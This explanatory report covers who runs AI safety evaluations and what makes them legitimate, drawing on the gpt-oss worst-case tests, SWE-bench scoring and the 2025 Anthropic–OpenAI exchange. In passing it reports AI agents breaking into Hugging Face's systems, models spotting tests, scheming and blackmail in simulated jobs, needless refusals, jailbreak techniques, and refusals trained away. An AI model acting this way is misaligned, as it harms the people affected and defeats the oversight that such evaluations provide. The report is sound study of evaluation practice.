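# Taking Part in Developer-Run and Independent AI Safety Evaluations, and What Makes Each Legitimate

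## What are developer-run and independent safety evaluations, and what does legitimacy mean here?

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review meant to show whether an AI model, or the company running it, poses serious risks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use evaluations to decide whether a model needs further safeguards before release. Governments, business customers and the public see only published results, which they use to decide how far to trust those developers. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Nonprofit research groups, consulting firms and government institutes do the rest.

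Who tests AI systems became a public dispute in 2026. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs with roughly the same access as an employee. When OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November, Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company kept the final say over much of what the evaluators would examine.

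Part of the disagreement is over terminology. An evaluation is developer-run when a company that builds AI models controls its design, execution and reporting, whether the company is testing its own model or a competitor's. It is independent when the developer being assessed does not control the methods, the conclusions or the publication. These categories can overlap, as when a company tests a competitor's model, and they don't cover every case, since a test by a hired outsider may fit neither.

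### What evaluators look at

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might ask it about a laboratory step that experts consider the hard part of making a biological weapon, and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. Such tests are easy to get wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cautions that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to build a weapon.

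In a test of safeguards, evaluators try to get around a model's refusals of dangerous requests by rephrasing the requests, using role-play, or gradually shifting a long conversation. Kumari describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic criticised relying on single prompts for these tests, because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

A conduct test examines what a model does without being asked. Testers give it an ordinary task, such as fixing a faulty program, and check whether it takes steps outside the assignment or gives a false account of its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears that models now recognise tests so well that good behaviour in them is losing its value as evidence.

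A review of company practice can be done without testing the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies that developers publish, item by item. One developer's policy received 90% for promising to share results with the public, government and its own board. It received 50% on replication because the developer promised to publish testing materials but did not require any outsider to repeat the tests.

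In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model first takes a capability test, and its safeguards are tested only if it crosses a danger threshold. If the capability test misses a dangerous capability, the safeguards may therefore never be tested.

### One model, five testers

In an invented example, a company named Alder has built a model named Heron, and testers want to find out whether Heron could help someone with no training in biology produce a dangerous virus. The table gives a typical pattern for each of five testers, but real agreements vary a good deal.

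| Tester | Who chooses the questions | Who supplies access | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder itself | Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| A rival developer | The rival | Alder, by selling queries or by a private exchange | The rival | The rival, unless the two companies agreed otherwise |
| A contracted evaluator | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with Alder | Alder | Alder, or the evaluator's donors | Whoever the contract names |
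| An embedded evaluator | The evaluator, within the areas Alder opens | Alder, including internal systems and staff | Alder, or outside funders | The evaluator, after Alder has checked for secrets |
| A government institute | The institute | Alder, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within the agreement |

Alder's own staff know Heron best and can look at anything. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, lists this as an advantage of self-assessment, along with methods that were then more mature than outsiders'. It also notes that companies may judge themselves leniently and often keep the results private.

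A rival has comparable skill, its own test suites and a motive to find fault. But Alder is unlikely to show a competitor how it trains its models, so the rival can normally test Heron only with the access a customer has.

A contracted evaluator works under an agreement with Alder but may not be paid. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR reports that METR has acknowledged it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it works with their unreleased models and gets partly free use of their products. An evaluator's role matters as much as whether it is paid. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors may check the developer's own assessment, test the same claim by different methods, or lend expertise to the developer's internal team. A virologist who writes questions for Alder's own test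 is lending expertise, and the result is still a developer-run evaluation.

An embedded evaluator works inside Alder with access close to an employee's, and can study Heron during training and the monitoring around it. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but that interest does not affect whether the argument about timing is sound. Each company decides what "employee-like" access includes. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers its assessors source code, training data and talks with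 engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models by agreement with developers. Such an institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need Alder's fees, but it still depends on Alder's permission and on the wishes of Alder's home government. AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and in September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until US authorities had judged them secure. A British minister announced the following month that access would resume, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

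Alder supplies the access in every row of the table, even to the rival, who buys queries on Alder's terms of sale. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They add that a system of evaluators can look formally independent while working largely on developers' terms.

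### Credibility is not legitimacy

Credibility is how far a finding should change the belief of an informed reader. A small calculation, with invented numbers, makes this exact. A reader puts the chance that Heron is dangerous at 20%. A sound test passes a safe model 95% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. If Heron passes, Bayes' rule gives the reader a new probability of danger:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

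If Alder instead runs the test several times and publishes only the best result, a dangerous model might earn a published pass 80% of the time and a safe one almost always. The announcement would read the same, but the probability that the model is dangerous would fall only from 20% to about 17%. Readers need to know how likely a dangerous model was to get the same published result, and the announcement doesn't tell them.

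An evaluator is legitimate when those affected have good reason to accept its authority to judge, and do accept it. Either condition can hold without the other. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, a 2008 article on regulators that operate largely without the state, the legal scholar Julia Black observes that lawyers and political scientists usually ask when a body deserves acceptance, while sociologists ask whether it gets it and why. She argues that bodies without legal force need acceptance more than others because they have no other way to make anyone change course. Most AI evaluators lack legal force. If Alder ignores a bad report, the evaluator can do little except hope that customers and ministers take it seriously.

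Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three reasons people accept an authority: it serves their interests, they think it is morally right, or it is so familiar that nobody questions it. Alder may welcome an evaluator because a clean report helps to sell Heron. A hospital buying Heron may trust the same evaluator because it took no money from Alder. Company audits show the third reason, since hardly anyone asks why accountants do them. Black, following Suchman, holds that self-interest is the least durable of these reasons and familiarity the most. If so, voluntary AI testing is fragile, since it depends in large part on the developer's self-interest.

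### Where legitimacy comes from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided a government's legitimacy into "input", meaning that citizens take part and their representatives respond to them, and "output", meaning that its policies work. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process in between. Applied to testing, these three types concern who had a say, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the results are right and useful. Black sorts the claims people make on regulators in a fairly similar way, into democratic, constitutional and performance claims, but has a separate category for claims about justice, meaning whether a body pursues the right ends.

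AI evaluation does poorly at giving people a say. Kalkar and colleagues complain that developers' priorities overwhelmingly shape the questions, and that catastrophic risks crowd out everyday harms to workers, patients or benefit claimants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* draws on field surveys that find the Global South underrepresented among evaluators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of AISI, a government body, as "strained", because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. That rating depends heavily on AISI's legal basis. Black gives the counterexample of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and is accepted by many firms in the trade even though its standing has no legal basis. A statute would give AISI a firmer mandate, but developers and other governments could have reason to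 accept its judgement without one.

For Heron, a fair procedure would mean that Alder knew the rules in advance and could answer the findings before publication, that its competitors faced the same test, and that readers could learn who paid and what the evaluator could not see. Evaluators have begun to write such rules down; over 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on ownership, payment and editorial control.

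Results are the hardest to judge, partly because a test can show that Heron has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Results must also be useful to somebody. A correct finding may still not help a hospital decide whether to buy if it arrives after the release or answers a question only Alder was asking.

Schmidt argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other, but that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, while a bad process can discredit both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union. A case from AI testing supports her point about good process. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days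 with the Astra model before release but gave it four. The voluntary disclosure standard it was following, NPR notes, says that 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio's candour is a good reason to trust it, but does not make up for the shortage of testing time.

But the comparison with the EU is limited, because citizens can see for themselves whether a policy has made them richer or safer, while readers of an evaluation can seldom check its result except by looking at how the evaluators produced it. A flaw in the procedure therefore damages an evaluator's legitimacy more than it would a government's.

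An accurate test can lack legitimacy. Suppose the rival developer correctly finds that Heron's safeguards fail in 30 of 100 attempts (again an invented figure). The rival chose the attempts, gave Alder no chance to reply, and published a week before launching a competing model. Anyone who repeats the attempts will get the same result, so the finding may well be credible. Alder, its customers and a regulator would still have good reason to reject the rival's authority to decide whether Heron should be on sale.

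An accepted test can also be inaccurate. Many organisations trust standard benchmarks, which send questions to a model through its programming interface and report a single accuracy score. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's answers change depending on how users access it and whether it can search the web. Organisations relying on such a score cannot know whether the version their users get is as accurate as the one tested, or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently. The paper warns that CAISI's draft guidelines for automated benchmarks could leave the same gap, in which case government endorsement would lead more people to accept a score that may not describe the product they use.

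An organisation can also be legitimate in one role but not in another. Black cites the argument that ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, is a legitimate technical coordinator but not a legitimate maker of wider policy, because few people can take part in its decisions. An evaluator might likewise be entitled to report how much help Heron gives a novice, but not to decide how much help is too much. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that several US states have begun to provide for, should apply criteria set by lawmakers and leave it to others to say which risks call for regulation.

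### Three decisions about taking part

Participation means submitting a model to an evaluation, or working on an evaluation as an evaluator, an expert or a state institute. It involves three decisions, and the people making them have different things to lose.

A developer decides whether to submit a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model to AISI within a month. But pressure from Washington makes it hard to say how far those decisions were Anthropic's own.

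An evaluator can accept or refuse the terms a company offers, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate them. The four organisations that signed with OpenAI in November 2026 got a view of its internal work that few outsiders have had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but said the agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

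A state or an individual expert decides whether to join a scheme that others run. For example, a government may invite another country's national institute to take part in joint tests, or a developer may invite a virologist onto its panel. Those who join lend their standing to the scheme. Black describes how regulators ally themselves with trusted bodies to gain trust, and how they can lose trust if an ally is distrusted. A scheme may also have to make concessions to get the support it wants. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them, and had to give up its blacklists of non-complying countries to get that help.

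## What can a developer's evaluation of its own models establish?

A developer's main advantages as a tester are early access and its staff's knowledge of the model. OpenAI used both before it released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. It planned to publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone would then be able to download and alter the models, and OpenAI could not take them back. It therefore wanted to know what a determined attacker could turn them into.

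*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. On most tests the altered models scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already judged to fall short of "High" capability. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

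Knowledge of the training data also helped. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material used to train gpt-oss. To check whether this had weakened the model's biology skills, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well in biology. An outsider who didn't know about the cut would have had no reason to make the comparison.

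Security is another reason for a developer to run such an experiment itself. The experiment produced models trained to be dangerous, and every outside group with a copy would be another place it could be stolen from. Only the developer can also act directly on a bad result, by retraining the model, adding safeguards or postponing the release. Anthropic, for example, used its own tests in deciding to release Claude Opus 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, one of the stricter sets of safeguards in its safety policy.

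Even with these advantages, a developer's tests are better at establishing danger than safety, since failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the models' hacking scores were probably lower bounds, since better tools or prompting could raise them.

Readers also have more reason to believe a developer when it admits something against its own interests than when it reassures them. According to Wallace and colleagues, for example, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, a classification that calls for extra safeguards. But a company can also use a claim of danger to advertise how powerful its model is.

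### Should outsiders rerun the test or review it?

OpenAI invited outsiders to review its worst-case experiment but not to repeat it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. A weaker attempt by outsiders would probably have revealed little about the worst case, so looking for gaps in OpenAI's methods and evidence was a better use of their time.

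This is a good argument about training the dangerous model, but it doesn't apply to testing the model afterwards. OpenAI had SecureBio test an altered version of gpt-oss on biology tasks. A developer can do the expensive training and let outsiders test the model, if it can give them secure access.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and early results from the same procedure on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory protocols, built a new test from protocols that had never appeared online, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have. Because the reviewers commented before OpenAI ran the experiment on gpt-oss, their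 advice could shape the experiment as well as the write-up.

In its own account, METR (2025) says it made 17 of the recommendations and judges that OpenAI carried out five of its six urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides by a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what these thresholds were or how it had set them. So the reviewers improved the measurements but did not learn what result would have counted as High.

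### Where bias enters

At each step below, the developer has to choose between reasonable options and knows which answer would be convenient, though no step requires anyone to lie.

A developer's conclusions about its own models depend partly on which tests it chooses. METR points out that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of the four main biology tests OpenAI used to judge it. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory procedure. Whether a model looked close to High therefore depended heavily on this one test. OpenAI was advised to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. That reason is sensible, and the models also fell short of experts on the new protocol test. But keeping ProtocolQA also made it easier to conclude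 that the models were below High.

The developer next chooses how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. A team that hopes for a low score has little reason to spend another month raising it. Wallace and colleagues tried several methods but acknowledge that they may have fallen short because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also turned down a recommendation to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best, because it expected little further gain. Uneven effort can also make the developer's own model look worse. The researchers did not give competitors' open models the same dangerous training, so their comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

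A developer also chooses how to score the results. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them. Treating that zero as ignorance would badly underestimate what an attacker could get from the model after removing the refusals. At METR's urging, OpenAI reported refusals separately from failures.

The choice of human comparison matters as much. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%. On the new protocol test, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold, which every model would have exceeded on the first test. There may be good reasons for using different baselines, but nobody outside OpenAI can check them without published criteria.

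Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They argue that needing so many attempts would deter an intruder who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-funded attacker searching public code offline might well make them. Testing with 12 attempts is therefore a fair way to assess the threat from the intruder, but a poor way to assess the threat from the offline attacker.

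The problem also arises, more subtly, when a developer decides which results to double-check. Alder's engineers will look for a bug if Heron scores alarmingly high, but they may move on to the next test if it scores low. OpenAI had good reason to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that overstated performance, but developers are less likely to notice an error that understates danger.

OpenAI also added other open models to its comparison while testing was under way. SecureBio had found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model. Two new open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared before the release, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Including them made sense, since an attacker could use them too. The new result was more reassuring, but OpenAI chose to add these models after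 seeing SecureBio's result, and its own staff ran the follow-up tests.

Finally, the developer decides what to report. In the model card, OpenAI summarised SecureBio's work as showing that the altered gpt-oss remained below o3 in reliability and depth. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the altered model performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Both statements can be true, because the card also covered longer tasks and manual probing, while the paper covered only four automated tests. Someone who read only the card would form a different view of the model from someone who read only the paper.

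### Ten set-ups and one published number

The effect of selective reporting can be calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder wants to publish Heron's harmful-answer rate, the share of dangerous requests that Heron answers. Alder could set up the test in ten equally defensible ways, which differ in the wording of the requests, the tools Heron may use and how graders treat partial answers. The ten results average 6%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

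If the results follow a normal distribution and are independent, the lowest of ten will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

6% − (1.54 × 1 point) ≈ 4.5%

Alder can publish 4.5% and describe that set-up accurately without making a false statement, but its figure is still a quarter below the average. Trying more set-ups lowers the expected minimum, though by less with each one added. The expected minimum is about 5.4% with two set-ups, 4.8% with five and 4.1% with twenty.

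The distortion is more serious if a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose Alder has promised to release Heron only if the rate is below 5%. A single set-up chosen in advance would give a result below 5% about 16% of the time. If Alder can choose from ten set-ups, the chance that at least one gives a result below 5% is about 82%.

Asking Heron more questions would not solve this, because a larger sample reduces only the random error within each set-up. The differences between set-ups remain, and the margin of error printed beside the 4.5% would not include them. Knowing how many set-ups Alder tried would help, because a reader who knew that 4.5% was the lowest of ten could add the 1.5 points back. The calculation assumes the set-ups are independent. If they are much alike, Alder gains less from trying another one.

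### What happened to one benchmark

Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, show how much the test set-up can matter. OpenAI concluded in 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, but developers had relied on it for years, and not only to advertise their models. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI explained that a model's ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of how the company rated the risk of models acting autonomously, so a high score also counted towards a higher risk rating.

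Developers did not all use the same tasks. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Anthropic used all 500 for later models. Such omissions are often innocent. For example, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers. The omissions also have a limited effect on scores. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would solve between 66.8% and 71.4% of the full 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

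Tools and repeated attempts made a larger difference. In *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic said it had dropped a planning tool used with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving the new models with two tools. It also gave separate "high compute" scores, for which the model made several attempts at once and another Anthropic model picked the best. Towards AI, a newsletter, reported two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that differed in a similar way, and Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* featured the higher one. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran its own test of Claude Sonnet 4 and got a lower score than Anthropic had.

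| Model | Who ran the test | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Plain | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Extra software around the model, on a subset of tasks | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Vals AI | Vals AI's own | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Two tools, all 500 tasks | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Several attempts at once, best one chosen | 80.2% |

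The most prominent figures, 70.3% for the older model and 72.7% for the newer, differ by 2.4 points. Comparing the two plain results, or the two enhanced ones, gives a gain of about 10 points. The change of set-up made Anthropic's progress look smaller than it was, so such changes don't always flatter the developer. But someone using the headline figures to judge how fast a risk was growing would have badly underestimated the rate.

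The scores from Vals AI and Anthropic differ by almost 8 points, but both could be correct, because each measures the model together with the software around it. Anthropic has noted that other developers greatly improved results from a single model by changing that software. It would be reasonable to expect a developer to use its own best set-up when it tests a model for danger. If a company advertises a score from many attempts at once, a danger test that allows only one attempt will understate what a customer can get from the model.

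### How far do the usual remedies help?

Developers can publish their methods, as Anthropic did fairly well in its Claude 4 announcement. It said that its main figures were the highest it had obtained with or without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. For four of the five tests that used this mode, it also gave the scores without it. This kind of disclosure reveals choices about scoring and lets outsiders repeat public tests. Outsiders still can't see runs that the developer never mentions, or tell how hard the team tried. Full publication may also be unwise for tests of dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms to avoid instructing attackers, so nobody can repeat it exactly from the paper.

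A public list of corrections helps readers follow changes made after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes one. Most of the early entries are trivial, such as a score that fell from 70.7% to 70.6%. But Anthropic also corrected its description of an earlier commitment, changing "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". It explained that the new wording matched the original promise. Without the list, few readers would have noticed that the commitment was narrower than they had thought.

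Pre-registration means fixing the tests, the scoring and the stopping rule before seeing any results. In the Heron example, Alder would have to name one of the ten set-ups in advance or promise to report all ten. Its published figure might still be too high or too low by chance, but Alder could no longer pick whichever result was most convenient. Pre-registration cannot prevent a weak plan, since a company can commit to easy tests and a small elicitation budget and still follow its plan faithfully.

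A plan also does little for outsiders if it stays secret, as OpenAI's thresholds did. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, so as a compromise it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before testing. Sharing them only with reviewers would allow an outside check without telling attackers which abilities the developer measures.

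Companies can also separate testers from the staff who want to ship the product. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss experiments and concluded that the altered models did not reach High. A group like this can resist a product manager who wants to stop testing early or score generously. But its members work for the same company under the same launch schedule, and they may never hear about runs the testers left out. A good decision on one model is weak evidence that the process is sound. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under AI Safety Level 3, but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

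Review by outsiders goes further, because the reviewers don't share the company's launch schedule. They can catch poorly chosen tests and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing a method cannot catch errors that arise only when someone runs the test, so it treats repeating tests as a separate check. Reviewers also depend on what the developer shows them. OpenAI limited the gpt-oss review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing it was wise.

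METR's account also had to pass OpenAI's review before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but METR did make one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. The review therefore left selective reporting largely unchecked in this case, since comparing drafts is one of the few ways an outsider could detect it.

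Academic peer review avoids this kind of control, but it is slow. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared as a poster at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but anyone had been able to download gpt-oss since August 2025.

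## What happens when one developer tests another's models?

The best-documented case of one developer testing another's models is an exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August.

### The exchange of 2025

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models for Anthropic: o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. They worked through the API, the programming interface that paying customers use, so neither saw an unreleased model. Each switched off some of the safety filters that run outside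 its models, because they would have blocked the test questions. Products such as ChatGPT may therefore behave differently from the models tested.

Anthropic mostly tested how the models behaved. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and Claude then scored the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event. A direct request was usually enough, though sometimes the simulated user had to give a flimsy excuse. On most of these tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, and it was the only model that did not struggle with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

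OpenAI tested whether models follow a developer's hidden instructions, resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and admit when they don't know something. It also looked for "scheming", which covers lying and cheating to reach a goal, by running each model 100 times through each of 13 simulated jobs. In one job, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that breaking the promise would get a much better result.

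| Test | Run by | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | o3: 100% | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: 100% |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini: few refusals, more false answers | Refusals as high as 70% |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 among the lowest rates | Sonnet 4 among the lowest rates |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% | Sonnet 4: under 1% |
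| Blackmail in a fictional office | Anthropic | o3: 9%; o4-mini: 1% | No comparable figure, because Anthropic altered the scenario for o3 and o4-mini |

Both companies warned against using such figures to rank the models, and Anthropic's results varied with the testing method. When Anthropic used a different automated tester, which tried many short conversations instead of a few long ones, o3 lost its advantage over Claude on misuse.

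### Attempts to repeat it

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, a 2025 news report, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini hoped such tests would become a regular practice, and both companies wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do something similar. But shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

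OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, reports that the companies and their lawyers discussed a binding contract that would cover models already on sale but not unreleased ones. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations still under way on 22 September. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on a second-hand summary. None of these accounts mentions a signed contract or a third developer in the talks.

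Even if the two had signed the contract, it would have had little effect on release decisions, because it covered only models that customers would already have been using. None of the four evaluators OpenAI named that November was a rival developer.

### Why agree, and why refuse?

A developer that agrees to a mutual test gets ideas its own staff haven't had. Bowman and colleagues point out that no single team can explore all the ways to design a test of conduct. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested for whistleblowing and odd quasi-spiritual talk, which OpenAI didn't usually prioritize. Running tests on an unfamiliar model also exposed faults in the tests, such as graders that misread a polite refusal.

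The tested developer can also gain public credit. OpenAI cited Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that OpenAI's reasoning models were its safest. Praise from a competitor is more credible than praise from a hired evaluator, because a competitor would rather have found something wrong.

But a rival also learns where the model breaks. Ehsan calls this a map of the model's abilities and weaknesses, and argues that trade-secret law would normally protect such information. He also raises the risk of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. These worries are less serious for a model on public sale, because a rival can learn a good deal as an ordinary customer, but relaxed filters and large volumes of queries make them more serious. A contract may be able to address them. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool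 that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX, itself an AI developer, would respect its terms. It reversed the decision in December after SpaceX accepted tighter limits on the use of the models and their answers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

The tester also takes a risk, because its questions pass through the tested company's servers, and the company could keep them and train its next model to answer them well. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that widely available safety tests could lead to models whose good behaviour is only superficial. It also warned that sharing results might make competitors less responsible, and suggested that developers share mainly how their models behave, and less about dangerous abilities. The 2025 exchange largely followed that pattern.

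Antitrust law makes lawyers nervous about almost any agreement between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from testing together. The companies disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied that safety work didn't need one. Two US senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious threats, such as loss of control over an AI system, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The 2025 exchange went ahead without an exemption, so antitrust law does not prevent all mutual testing. The legal risk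 would probably be greater if two companies also agreed to delay their products when a test went badly, since this could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

Lawyers may worry even more about liability. If a rival warns a company about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, anyone harmed can use the warning as evidence in court. Elon Musk, who supports mutual testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This liability benefits the public because it makes warnings hard to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason not to receive them. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, since companies that don't take part avoid creating a record of warnings.

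### Reciprocity and leniency

A company that expects its rival to test it next will hesitate to publish an unfair report. It may also hesitate to publish an accurate but damaging one, because the rival could still retaliate.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alder and a rival, Birch, test each other in rounds, and each always finds a real flaw. A blunt report gains its writer 3 points of credit and loses the tested company 5. A soft report changes neither company's score. If there is only one round, each company does better by being blunt, whatever the other does, so both are blunt. Each ends up at 3 − 5 = −2, and the public learns about both flaws.

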